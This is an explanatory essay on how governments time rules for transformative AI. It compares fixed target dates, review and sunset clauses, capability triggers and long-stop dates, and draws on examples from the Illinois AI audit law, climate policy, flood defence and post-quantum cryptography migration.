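# Planning horizons for governing transformative technology: fixed target dates and adaptive governance

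## Horizons, target dates, reviews and triggers

Planners writing rules for a new technology decide what the rules require, and of whom. They also decide how far ahead to look when judging a rule's consequences, and whether a measure should start on a calendar date or when agreed evidence arrives. They can make these two timing decisions separately. Governments have faced both over flood defences, nuclear power and greenhouse gas emissions. They now face them over artificial intelligence, where experts disagree about whether the largest changes will come within a few years or take several decades.

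Transformative AI is the usual term for AI that would change civilisation on a large scale. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under uncertainty, lists some markers, such as AI making half of all people permanently unemployable or doubling the global rate of technological progress. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach this or another stated level. They are best expressed as probability distributions over years, because a single year hides how unsure the forecaster is.

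This section distinguishes the terms with a running example, a duty on developers of the most capable AI systems to have an outside party audit their safety work. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to enact such a duty. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden, sets out its terms. The duty applies to developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. From 1 January 2028, they must retain an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of each report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

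### Planning horizon, target date, lead time

A planning horizon is the furthest point in time whose consequences a plan takes into account. A target date is a calendar date by which someone must reach a stated result or a rule must apply. The first Illinois audits have a target date of 1 January 2028, which would be the same whether a legislator who voted for the act considered harms only up to 2029 or as far ahead as 2060. A plan can also have a distant horizon and no target date, as when engineers design a river wall with the sea level of 2100 in mind but leave open the year in which to raise it.

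Confusing the two leads to bad inferences. Being unable to forecast 2050 is no reason for a legislature to avoid setting a date in 2028. A distant harm may still need an early first deadline because of lead time, the time between deciding on a measure and the measure working. In Illinois, the audit duty starts just under eighteen months after the governor's signature, and the first reports will come later still. Some of that time has to go into preparing auditors and a way to vet them, because the duty cannot be carried out without auditors. The act requires them to have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and they are of little use to a regulator who cannot tell which of them are competent. In September 2026 California's governor signed laws that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's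 *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

### Review date and sunset clause

A review date is when someone must re-examine a rule, which stays in force unless it is changed. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature or a minister renews it. The UK Government's *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013) likewise distinguish a sunset provision, which makes legislation "cease to have effect at a particular point in time", from a review provision, which requires a person to examine how effective the legislation has been.

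Review clauses and sunset clauses both set a date for reconsidering a rule, but they differ in what happens if officials do nothing. A rule with a review clause stays in force even if officials skip the review, or publish a damning one that everybody ignores, while a rule with a sunset clause expires unless they renew it. Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues (2005), in *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses*, describe the reasoning behind sunsets as shifting the burden of proof to the people who want to keep a rule, who have to make the case for it again.

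A regulation can have both a review deadline and a sunset clause. A government statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2011) committed British ministers to publish a review of each regulation under the policy within five years of its start. Where a sunset clause applied, they might also have to renew the regulation to keep it in force. Under the UK Government's *Updated statutory post-implementation review guidance (web version)* (2023), the review must be completed and published by the deadline, so the officials responsible have to start gathering evidence well before then. Any amendment comes after the review and needs its own lead time.

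### Signpost and trigger

A signpost is an indicator that someone watches to learn whether a plan still fits the facts. A trigger is the value of a signpost at which an agreed action must start. The sea level at a tide gauge is a signpost, and a rise of 80 centimetres could be a trigger. For AI, the signpost might be models' scores on a test of dangerous knowledge, and the trigger a particular score. A regulator can monitor signposts for years without setting a trigger, but monitoring alone doesn't commit anyone to act.

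The two terms come from a school of planning that deals with deep uncertainty, a situation in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would give them. Under ordinary risk, by contrast, an insurer can estimate the number of house fires next year. *Adapt or Perish* (Walker, 2014) also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes in its definition, and recommends a procedure for such cases. Planners draw up a basic plan and list the ways it could fail. They choose signposts that would give early signs of each failure, set triggers on them, and prepare the responses in advance, including the engineering studies and political groundwork. If monitoring shows that even these responses cannot achieve the plan's aims, they reassess the whole plan.

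Where to set the trigger depends on lead time. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, a chapter on a related method from Dutch water management, calls a signal timely if it leaves enough time to prepare a new measure and have it working before the old one fails. In the simplest case:

trigger level = failure level − (rate of change × lead time)

Suppose a river wall can cope with one metre of sea-level rise and its replacement takes twenty years to build. If the sea rises by one centimetre a year, building must start when it has risen 80 centimetres. If it rises by two centimetres a year, building must start at 60. A planner who uses a trigger therefore still has to estimate the rate of change, but only over the twenty-year lead time rather than a century.

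In AI policy, the best-known use of triggers is the if-then commitment, a promise to take a specified protective step if an AI system shows a specified capability. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could guide a malicious user through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer may deploy the model only where determined users reliably fail to get that help, and may store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. If the developer cannot meet those conditions, it must hold back. Because the promise contains no date, people can agree to it whether they expect the capability next year or never. The primer also recommends a buffer, similar to the subtraction in the river-wall example but without numbers, so that the protective step starts when tests suggest the capability is near.

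Adaptive governance is the wider category, covering rules that include a procedure for gathering evidence and revising the rules in response. In *Adaptive Regulation*, Schrepel (2026) calls a law adaptive only if it has monitoring, some logic for when to revise, a legal route for making the revision, and institutions that learn. He contrasts this with "future-proof" drafting, in which legislators choose words broad enough to cover technologies that do not exist yet. Broad wording may cover many new technologies, but it does not require anyone to check whether the rule still works.

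### One audit rule, written five ways

The table below gives five versions of the audit duty, with invented wording. One is a trigger with a long-stop date, which is the date by which a rule takes effect even if its condition has not been met.

| Version | Wording | Who must act | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed start date | From 1 January 2028, every large developer must have a yearly outside audit. | Developers hire auditors, and the attorney general pursues those who do not. | The duty binds from that day, and a developer without an auditor is in breach. |
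| Review date | The audit duty is in force. By 1 January 2031 the regulator must publish a review of it. | The regulator reviews. The legislature makes any change. | The duty continues as it was. |
| Sunset clause | The audit duty is in force until 1 January 2031, unless the legislature renews it. | Supporters of the duty must win a second vote. | The duty ends. |
| Capability trigger | The audit duty begins when a model passes a set threshold on a test of dangerous capabilities. | Somebody must run the test and declare the result. | The duty never begins. |
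| Trigger with a long-stop date | The audit duty begins when a model passes the threshold, or on 1 January 2030, whichever is earlier. | Testers can bring the start forward. | The duty begins on 1 January 2030. |

The start date, the trigger and the long-stop date determine how the duty begins, while the review date and the sunset clause determine what happens to it later. A single statute can therefore combine one from each group.

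The last column matters most, since legislatures are busy and can always do nothing. If they do nothing, a fixed start date brings audits into force, and opponents have to win a repeal to stop them. Under a sunset clause, the audits end on the set date unless supporters win a renewal. The particular weakness of a bare capability trigger is that it may fail to fire either because no model has reached the threshold or because nobody has looked properly. The Carnegie Endowment primer warns that a model that seems to lack a capability in testing may show it under different prompts, after further training or with extra tools. A long-stop date limits the damage from a missed signal, but the audits may then start too early.

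Illinois set a date for the earliest possible start, nearly the opposite of a long-stop, which sets the latest. Its duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A company that crosses the thresholds early in 2027 therefore has until 1 January 2028, and one that crosses them in 2030 has 90 days.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The standard explanation of why it is hard for a legislature to time its action on a technology comes from *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. Early in a technology's life, people can steer it easily, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

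*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. The effects are now obvious, but change is hard because of entrenchment, which means that other technologies have come to depend on the car and would have to change with it. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political mechanism, the growth of constituencies with an interest in keeping the technology as it is.

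The timing of a rule is therefore a separate problem from its content. Two legislatures could pass the same audit rule and both fail, one because it acted before anyone knew what to audit, the other because the industry had already grown around unaudited products. Waiting gives a legislature more knowledge but less control, and nobody can tell in advance when the loss of control will start to outweigh the gain in knowledge.

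Option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known, is therefore a reason both to wait and to act early. A government that delays regulating can still choose which rule to write, but any rule may become harder to introduce while it waits.

Collingridge saw no hope of solving the problem through better prediction. He advised making decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover mistakes quickly and undo them cheaply. Croy reasonably objects that keeping decisions easy to correct costs money, and that a planner who could not foresee air pollution in 1908 would not have known to pay for measuring it. Planners therefore need some ability to predict first. Croy thinks they usually have some, and points out that forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than anyone in 1908 could have said about the petrol car.

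Past experience is also evidence against the bleakest form of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to decades of fairly successful control of pollution, civil aviation and nuclear power. New machines often cause harm in familiar ways, such as by emitting known pollutants, and engineers in aviation and nuclear power could build layers of precaution into a limited number of well-run systems. The article finds control hardest where the mechanism of harm is new, where the risk depends on how people respond to the technology, or where the capability is diffuse and poorly defined. General-purpose AI meets all three conditions to some degree, so the dilemma is probably more severe for AI than it was for power stations.

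### Length and form

Since length and form are separate choices, there are four combinations, and real plans exist for each.

| | Action tied to a date | Action tied to a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| **Horizon of years** | Illinois audit duty, from 1 January 2028 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as of 2024 |
| **Horizon of decades** | UK Climate Change Act, net zero by 2050 | Thames Estuary 2100, flood defence for London |

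The Illinois statute has no stated horizon, and it is in the top row because all its provisions take effect within a few years. The AI company Anthropic promised in its policy to have stronger security and safeguards against misuse in place once its models reached set capability levels, and to pause if it could not. Britain passed its Climate Change Act in 2008, more than four decades before the Act's target year. In 2019 Parliament raised the target from an 80 per cent cut in emissions to net zero but kept the date, so a fixed date can be combined with a changing rule. The year in the name of Thames Estuary 2100 is a horizon. The planners looked that far ahead but made the larger works depend on what monitoring shows about the river and the sea.

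Several positions on governing AI start from these choices. Advocates of long horizons want planners to consider consequences decades out, because some protections take that long to build and some harms last that long. Defenders of target dates argue that a date helps companies and officials prepare and lets everyone else hold them accountable. Supporters of adaptive governance reply that nobody yet knows enough to settle the rules, so they should change as evidence comes in. Proponents of delay want governments to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, until a set year or until stated conditions are met. Others would combine the forms, with triggers that can start a measure early and dates by which it must start.

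## The case for planning decades ahead

Governments often plan for technology ten to thirty years ahead. Britain's net-zero target was 31 years away when Parliament adopted it in 2019. Some reasons for planning this far ahead reflect only a preference for round numbers, but others come from engineering and the pace at which institutions work, and these apply to almost any large technology.

### Where long horizons come from

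The plainest reason to plan decades ahead is that some equipment lasts that long. A coal power station can run for forty years or more, so a ministry that approves one today affects emissions in the 2060s. Large projects can also take decades to complete. London had no working barrier across the Thames until 1982, 29 years after a storm surge killed more than 300 people in eastern England. In AI, operators usually write off the chips in a data centre over five or six years, while the buildings, power lines and power stations last for decades. Long-lived capital is therefore a good reason to plan AI's electricity supply to 2050, but not to fix rules about particular models that far ahead.

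General-purpose technologies, which find uses across most of the economy, also spread slowly. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David calculated that electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and took roughly two more decades to reach half. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), use David's work to explain why productivity barely moved for nearly forty years after Edison's station opened. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which meant changing how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

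Law and research also have long lead times. The conference that wrote the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea opened in 1973 and adopted the text in 1982, and the convention entered into force in 1994. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. New research fields can take a decade to produce experts whom governments can consult. Forethought gives this as one reason to keep some slow projects going even when AI may move fast.

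Round numbers have a weaker justification. In a foresight exercise, planners write several scenarios and need a common year for comparing them. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) describes one such exercise by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, which runs to 2030. OECD staff combined trend analysis with horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change. Their scenarios range from a plateau in AI progress to acceleration, with no probabilities attached. The year 2030 is a convenient end point, and an official who copies it into a target turns it into a deadline, though the scenarios' writers had no evidence that anything in particular would happen by then.

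### How net zero came to have a date

The 2050 date for net-zero emissions has a firmer basis. Warming from carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to the total amount people have ever emitted. Any temperature limit therefore implies a carbon budget, the amount people can still emit before warming exceeds that limit.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, worked through this in its 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming. For an even chance of staying within 1.5°C, it put the budget from the start of 2018 at about 580 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The world was emitting about 42 billion tonnes a year, enough to use up the budget in fourteen years. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero, they use only half as much over the same period:

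budget = ½ × current annual emissions × years taken to reach zero

These figures give the world about 28 years, or until around 2045. Most of the pathways in the panel's report cut emissions faster at first, by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030, which allows more time for the remaining cuts. They reach net zero around 2050, with the middle half doing so between 2045 and 2055.

The date depended on two choices by governments as well as on physics. They had to choose the temperature limit, and for 2°C the same report gave a date around 2070. They also had to choose how much risk to accept, since requiring a two-in-three chance of staying within 1.5°C cuts the carbon budget to 420 billion tonnes. Once they had made those choices, the date could be calculated from measured quantities to within about a decade.

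AI has no agreed equivalent. The nearest candidate is computing power. Erdil (2025) used it to estimate when AI might overtake human work in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI. He assumed that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or roughly 10²⁵ for everyone alive. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate, then in twenty years spending $10 trillion a year would buy 10²⁶, ten times the human total. Erdil considers twenty years a reasonable default estimate for when AI work would become more important to the economy than human work.

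The result depends heavily on the figure for the brain. Joseph Carlsmith, who reviewed the evidence in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy, thought that anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second might be enough to match a brain. Growing at a constant rate from the 2024 total to Erdil's figure means doubling about every sixteen months, so a hundredfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by about nine years in either direction.

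Erdil's calculation forecasts when something will happen, whereas a carbon budget limits how much people can emit if they want to avoid a stated harm. Nobody has found a relation between computing power and harm that would let a government cap the world's total computing power and calculate a target year from that cap. The computing threshold in the Illinois act only determines which developers the law covers. Using 2050 as the horizon for an AI plan is therefore a choice of convenience, which is fine as long as nobody mistakes the date for a research finding.

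### Dated programmes for AI

Governments and philanthropists have nonetheless attached dates to AI.

| Programme | Year | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| AI Plus (China) | 2027 | Take-up of new smart devices and AI agents above 70 per cent |
| AI Plus (China) | 2030 | Take-up above 90 per cent |
| AI Plus (China) | 2035 | A new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" |
| Digital Decade (EU) | 2030 | At least 75 per cent of firms using cloud computing, big data or AI |
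| AI2050 (Schmidt Sciences) | 2050 | No numerical target |

China's cabinet, the State Council, published the AI Plus targets in August 2025. The last target date, 2035, comes from the political calendar, since the Communist Party also aims to have "basically" modernised the country by then. The EU's target year is simply the end of the decade. Both sets of targets are for spreading AI through the economy, and a government could meet them all without making any AI system safer.

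They may not even show that AI has changed much. Kapoor and Narayanan warn against counting users without counting hours. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Similarly, a European firm that stores its files in the cloud can count towards the 75 per cent without using AI.

AI2050, by contrast, uses its date as a planning horizon rather than a target. Eric and Wendy Schmidt's philanthropy launched the program in 2022 with $125 million to spend over five years. The program asks researchers to imagine that AI has turned out very well for society by 2050, and then to work out which problems people must have solved along the way. Its grants fund current work and don't require results in 2050.

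### Erdil's argument for a twenty-year median

None of these programmes depends on a forecast of how fast AI will improve, but Erdil has made one. In April 2025 his median estimate was that remote work, meaning any job that a person can do from home, would be fully automated in about twenty years. He gave a chance of about 30 per cent that this would happen within ten years.

He starts from revenue because he thinks it is a more reliable trend than impressions of how clever AI has become. American jobs that can be done remotely pay about $7.4 trillion a year in wages. He estimates the worldwide figure at roughly $20 trillion, allowing for the smaller share of such jobs in other countries. He then calculates that Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at a constant percentage rate.

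Erdil expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, but after adjusting for inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. In his preferred forecast for AI, the growth rate falls by about 30 per cent with each doubling. Nvidia's revenue was running at about $160 billion a year when he wrote, about seven doublings short of $20 trillion. Those doublings would take seven years at one year each, but about 26 years if the first took a year and the growth rate then fell as he expects.

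Erdil's next premise is that AI will not escape this slowdown by improving itself. Many people with shorter timelines expect a software-only singularity, in which AI automates AI research and the resulting software speeds up the research further, without needing many more chips. Erdil doubts this because researchers do much more than write code, and they also need computing power for experiments and data from the real world, which more thinking would not provide. He concedes that these arguments are "not very strong", and estimates a chance of about 10 per cent that, within a decade, algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubles.

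Erdil also expects AI workers to be expensive. Computers outperform people most at tasks the human brain did not evolve to do, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at open-ended online research. Because the advantage shrinks as AI moves into work that people do well, he thinks automating all remote work will at first take at least as much computing power as the brains now doing it. In early 2025 the AI industry was earning only about $10,000 a year per high-end chip, close to the world's average income per person.

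Events in 2026 have challenged the first two premises. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, and by the middle of 2026 the leading AI companies were earning more than it had projected. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, used revenue as evidence in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), so people on both sides of the argument now watch revenue. Another year of rapid growth doesn't refute a forecast of later slowing, but it does make the seven-year extrapolation harder to dismiss.

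The premise about AI research has held up less well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's programmers went from writing code by hand to working with agents that can write and edit entire files. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30 per cent, nearly twice the earlier estimate. If that is roughly right, AI research may be much easier to automate than remote work in general, which Erdil denied. His point about experiments holds up better, because the Redwood update relies on software tasks whose results are cheap to check, unlike those of a large training run.

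There is less evidence on cost. Google announced in May 2026 that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92 in fees. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google had not reported any check for copied code. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help. One such project is not enough to tell whether agents would be cheap across all remote work.

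Forethought's 2026 essay still gives Erdil's median as 2045, but adds that his forecasts have shifted earlier since 2023. His dates also depend on the milestone. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his 2025 median for American economic growth above 5 per cent was 2055 to 2060, at least a decade after his date for automating remote work. A planner concerned with tax revenue would therefore take a different horizon from his forecasts than one concerned with what AI systems can do.

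### AI as normal technology

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to have profound effects, but over decades, even if the technology itself improves quickly. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They argue that a better model changes the economy only after four stages: researchers improve the methods, companies build products, people start using them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage can only go so fast, and faster research does little to help organisations and laws adapt sooner.

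Safety concerns slow the spread of AI wherever errors can do serious harm. A review of about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A sepsis-prediction tool from the software company Epic shows why buyers are careful. It performed well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information that would not exist when the prediction was needed.

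Learning in the real world is slow as well. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because developers could not put unsafe cars on the roads to gather data. Much of a company's knowledge is also unwritten, so an AI system has to learn it on the job, one organisation at a time.

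The paper also argues that good test results are a poor guide to usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on the bar exam, but exams reward recall, and lawyers spend much of their time on judgements that have no single right answer. The paper predicts that people will move to new tasks as AI makes the old ones cheap, so there would be no single moment when machines take over the economy.

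*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) argued that this reasoning would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because the main limits lie outside the software. But in his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He doubted that even this would transform the world quickly, because new medical treatments would still need clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years.

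In new tests, his team also measured accuracy and reliability separately in models that three leading companies had released over about two years. An agent with 70 per cent accuracy might always succeed at the same 70 per cent of tasks, or might fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten. A business can automate work with the first kind of agent but can do little with the second. Accuracy had risen steeply over the period, but reliability had risen by only five to ten percentage points. Even in software engineering, where people have taken up AI agents fastest, he thought the final stage of adaptation had hardly begun.

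Progress in 2026 has confirmed that capabilities can rise quickly, which the authors never disputed, but it has barely tested their claim about adaptation. That claim would take years to refute, which makes it risky to rely on. *AI is not normal technology* objects that a gradual start does not show that the rest will follow the path of electricity. The objection is fair, because people had to redesign the electric factory themselves. If AI agents can do much of the reorganising this time, the forty-year precedent is much weaker.

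Slow adoption also does not protect against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged this in May 2026, in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the labour market but not of the risks. A criminal with a capable model can do harm without retraining a workforce or waiting for a regulator. Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence therefore supports a horizon of decades for schools, labour law and taxation, but gives no reason to expect decades to prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks.

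The authors expect change to take decades, but they do not set dates for it or want a detailed plan for a distant year. When asked to describe 2035 or 2045, they decline, saying that the outcome depends on choices institutions have yet to make. They recommend resilience, meaning defences spread across society that help it absorb harms nobody predicted.

### Planning for 2050 and starting in 2050

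Where lead times are long, a distant target date is a reason to start early, although critics are right that some officials use it as an excuse to wait. London took 29 years to get from a disastrous flood to a working barrier. Another city that took as long and wanted a barrier by 2050 would have had to start in 2021.

A carbon budget lets planners calculate the effect of delay. Each year of unchanged emissions uses up 42 billion tonnes, and on a straight-line path this shortens the time left to reach zero by two years, because a year has passed and the deadline is also a year earlier. AI has no such shrinking budget, so planners have to create urgency in other ways, such as by setting interim target dates. China's AI Plus includes such dates, and Britain's five-year carbon budgets serve the same purpose for net zero.

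People who worried about AI before ChatGPT appeared in 2022 reasoned the same way. According to Forethought, "short timelines" then meant ten to twenty years, and people who held them concluded that work should begin at once because preparation would be slow. Erdil's median is at the far end of that range, though it now counts as long. His forecast also gives about a 30 per cent chance that remote work will be fully automated by 2035. Work on any safeguard that takes ten years to build should have begun in 2025 to be ready by then.

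## The case for fixed target dates

A plan that looks ahead to 2050 may show that work on a safeguard should start this year, but it gives nobody a strong reason to start now rather than next year. Supporters of target dates think a date can provide that reason. They argue that it binds future governments, lets firms invest with confidence, helps many parties act together, and makes failure visible. Because these are arguments for having a date at all, they can be made for one two years away or thirty, although more elections fall before the later one.

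The theory behind the first two claims comes from economics. The best practical example is in cryptography, where governments have set dates for replacing today's encryption even though nobody knows when an attacker will be able to break it.

### Why a government may break a good promise

Suppose a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams or levees there. If people believe the announcement, they build elsewhere and the government spends nothing. But if they build on the plain anyway, levees become worth their cost because there is now a town to protect, and the government builds them. Anyone who foresees this will ignore the announcement and build on the plain.

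The example comes from Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which helped win them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics. The paper identified the problem of time inconsistency, in which the plan that was best when the government made it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

Their argument needs only two periods. Firms and households make an early choice, the government then sets a policy, and people respond to it. When the government sets the policy, the early choice is in the past, so it adjusts the policy until:

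direct effect of the policy on welfare + effect through later choices = 0

A government planning before the first period would include another term, because people make their early choices partly on the basis of the policy they expect:

direct effect + effect through later choices + effect through early choices = 0

Each effect here is the gain or loss from a small change in the policy. The two conditions agree only if expectations do not influence early choices, or if those choices do not affect welfare. Otherwise, a government that always chooses what is best from that point on does worse than one that keeps to its original plan.

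The government in this argument weighs all the future effects of each decision, so the problem doesn't come from short-sightedness. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that it doesn't require a greedy ruler or citizens with conflicting goals either. The argument changed the debate about rules. As Fischer (1988) recounts, until 1977 discretion had seemed at least as good as any rule, because a government with discretion could always choose to do what the rule required.

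Legislatures already deal with this problem in patent law. Once somebody has invented a drug, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but a government known to do that would get fewer new drugs. Legislatures therefore fix the length of a patent in advance. Kydland and Prescott suspected that oil companies in the 1970s had no such commitment to rely on, and were holding back from developing new sources of oil because they expected price controls.

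### When a date changes what a firm does

The same reasoning applies to safety rules. In an invented example, a government announces in 2026 that an AI company must meet a new security standard by 2030. Meeting the standard would prevent $40 million of harm to the public, and preparing in time would cost the company $10 million. If the company is unprepared and the government enforces the rule, the company has to suspend its service while it catches up, which costs it $30 million and its customers another $20 million.

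| | Government enforces in 2030 | Government postpones |
|---|---|---|
| **Company has prepared** | Company −10, society +30 | Company −10, society −10 |
| **Company has not prepared** | Company −30, society −10 | Company 0, society 0 |

The figures are in millions of dollars, and those for society include the company.

Suppose first that the government can revise the date. If the company is ready in 2030, enforcing the date is better for society than postponing it (+30 against −10). If the company is not ready, postponing is better (0 against −10). The company can predict in 2026 that the government will postpone the date if it isn't ready. Preparing would cost the company $10 million and not preparing would cost it nothing, so it does not prepare, and society gains nothing.

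If the government cannot postpone, the company must choose between spending $10 million to prepare and losing $30 million. It therefore prepares, and society gains $30 million. The government does better here without the option to postpone, even though keeping options open is usually valuable.

Real dates fall between these extremes. The company prepares if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above one third, because the expected loss from waiting (that chance multiplied by $30 million) then exceeds the $10 million cost of preparing. It waits at a 25 per cent chance, when the expected loss is $7.5 million, and invests at 50 per cent, when the expected loss is $15 million. The date has to be more credible when preparation is more expensive, though it doesn't have to be unbreakable. If preparing cost $25 million, the company would need to think the chance of enforcement was above five in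 six.

An industry with many firms adds another difficulty, since no single firm can force a postponement by being unready. A firm that expects its rivals to prepare will expect enforcement and prepare, but if it expects them to wait, it will expect a postponement and wait. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, so a target date works partly because each firm believes the others take it seriously.

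Kydland and Prescott suggested making commitments more credible by keeping rules simple enough that any departure is obvious, and by making them slow to change except in emergencies. They proposed, for instance, that Congress pass rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years. A date in a statute has some of this protection, but a legislature can still amend its own laws, as the EU's did in 2026 when it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

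Their argument supports commitment in general and allows for policies that depend on observed events, so a trigger written into law could also bind a government. The practical advantage of a date is that a government looking for an excuse can dispute a test result, but not whether 1 January 2030 has arrived.

Commitment can also bind a government to a rule that turns out to be wrong. In the example, suppose the security standard has a probability q of proving useless, but does no harm beyond its cost. A binding date then yields an expected gain of 40 × (1 − q) − 10, which is positive only if q is below three quarters. Commitment can therefore be worthwhile even when the standard is more likely than not to prove useless.

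### Mosca's inequality

Secure communication online depends on key establishment, in which two computers agree on a secret key over an open line, and on digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software. The usual methods for both, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any practical time. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster, could solve them.

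Nobody has built a quantum computer that can break widely used encryption, and forecasts of when someone will differ widely. GAO's *Federal Actions Needed to Prepare for Emerging Cyber Threat* (2026), a report from the US Congress's auditors, cites experts who expect one within 10 to 20 years. It attributes the spread to uncertainty over how fast the number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, will grow and how many an attack needs. Estimates of how many are needed have been falling. *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* (Valsorda, 2026) describes two papers that appeared about a week apart in the spring. In one, Google sharply cut its estimate of the resources needed to break a common elliptic-curve system. In the other, researchers at Oratomic found that as few as 10,000 physical qubits might be enough on some types of hardware.

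Waiting for a quantum computer before replacing the encryption would still be a mistake, because spies can copy and store encrypted messages today and read them once they have one. This strategy is known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems meant to keep data secret for a long time must migrate especially early. His rule of thumb, now called Mosca's inequality, compares three lengths of time:

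- x is how many years the data must stay secret
- y is how many years it will take to migrate to new encryption
- z is how many years remain until somebody can break the old encryption

If x + y > z, the work is already late.

Suppose a health service must keep its records secret for 10 years, needs 8 years to migrate to new encryption, and faces an attacker who will be able to break the old encryption in 15 years. If it starts migrating today, it will still be sending some records under the old encryption just before year 8. Those records must stay secret until year 18, but the attacker can read them from year 15. Everything the service sends under the old encryption after year 5 is exposed for part of the time it should be secret. To avoid this, the service would have had to start three years ago.

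The health service can reach a decision without knowing z, the number of years until the attack. It knows roughly how long its records must stay secret and can estimate how long migration takes. Unless it can be confident that the attack is more than 18 years away, it should start now. A wide range of forecasts therefore strengthens the case for starting now, because the harm occurs if the attack comes early in that range.

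Valsorda makes the same point more bluntly, saying the test is whether anyone can be sure that no such computer will exist in 2030. With this test alone, a planner could justify almost any expense by asking people to rule out a disaster. It is persuasive here because replacement methods exist, the cost of adopting them is limited, and a failure would expose a great many people.

### The American migration dates

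The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three standards for post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but should resist attack by quantum ones, in August 2024. A 2022 presidential memorandum had already set 2035 as the target date for the whole federal government (The Hacker News, 2026).

In November 2024, NIST published a draft timetable that would first "deprecate" an old method, meaning that people could still use it at their own risk, and later disallow it (NIST, 2024). In June 2026, President Trump's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026) moved some of the dates forward. NIST published its final timetable in October 2026 in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026).

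| Document | First date | Last date |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential memorandum, 2022 | None for the whole government | 2035 for federal systems |
| NIST draft, November 2024 | Weaker versions of the old methods deprecated after 2030 | All disallowed after 2035 |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Key establishment on the most sensitive systems by the end of 2030 | Digital signatures on those systems by the end of 2031 |
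| NIST final report, October 2026 | All versions of the old methods deprecated after 2030 | All disallowed after 2035 |

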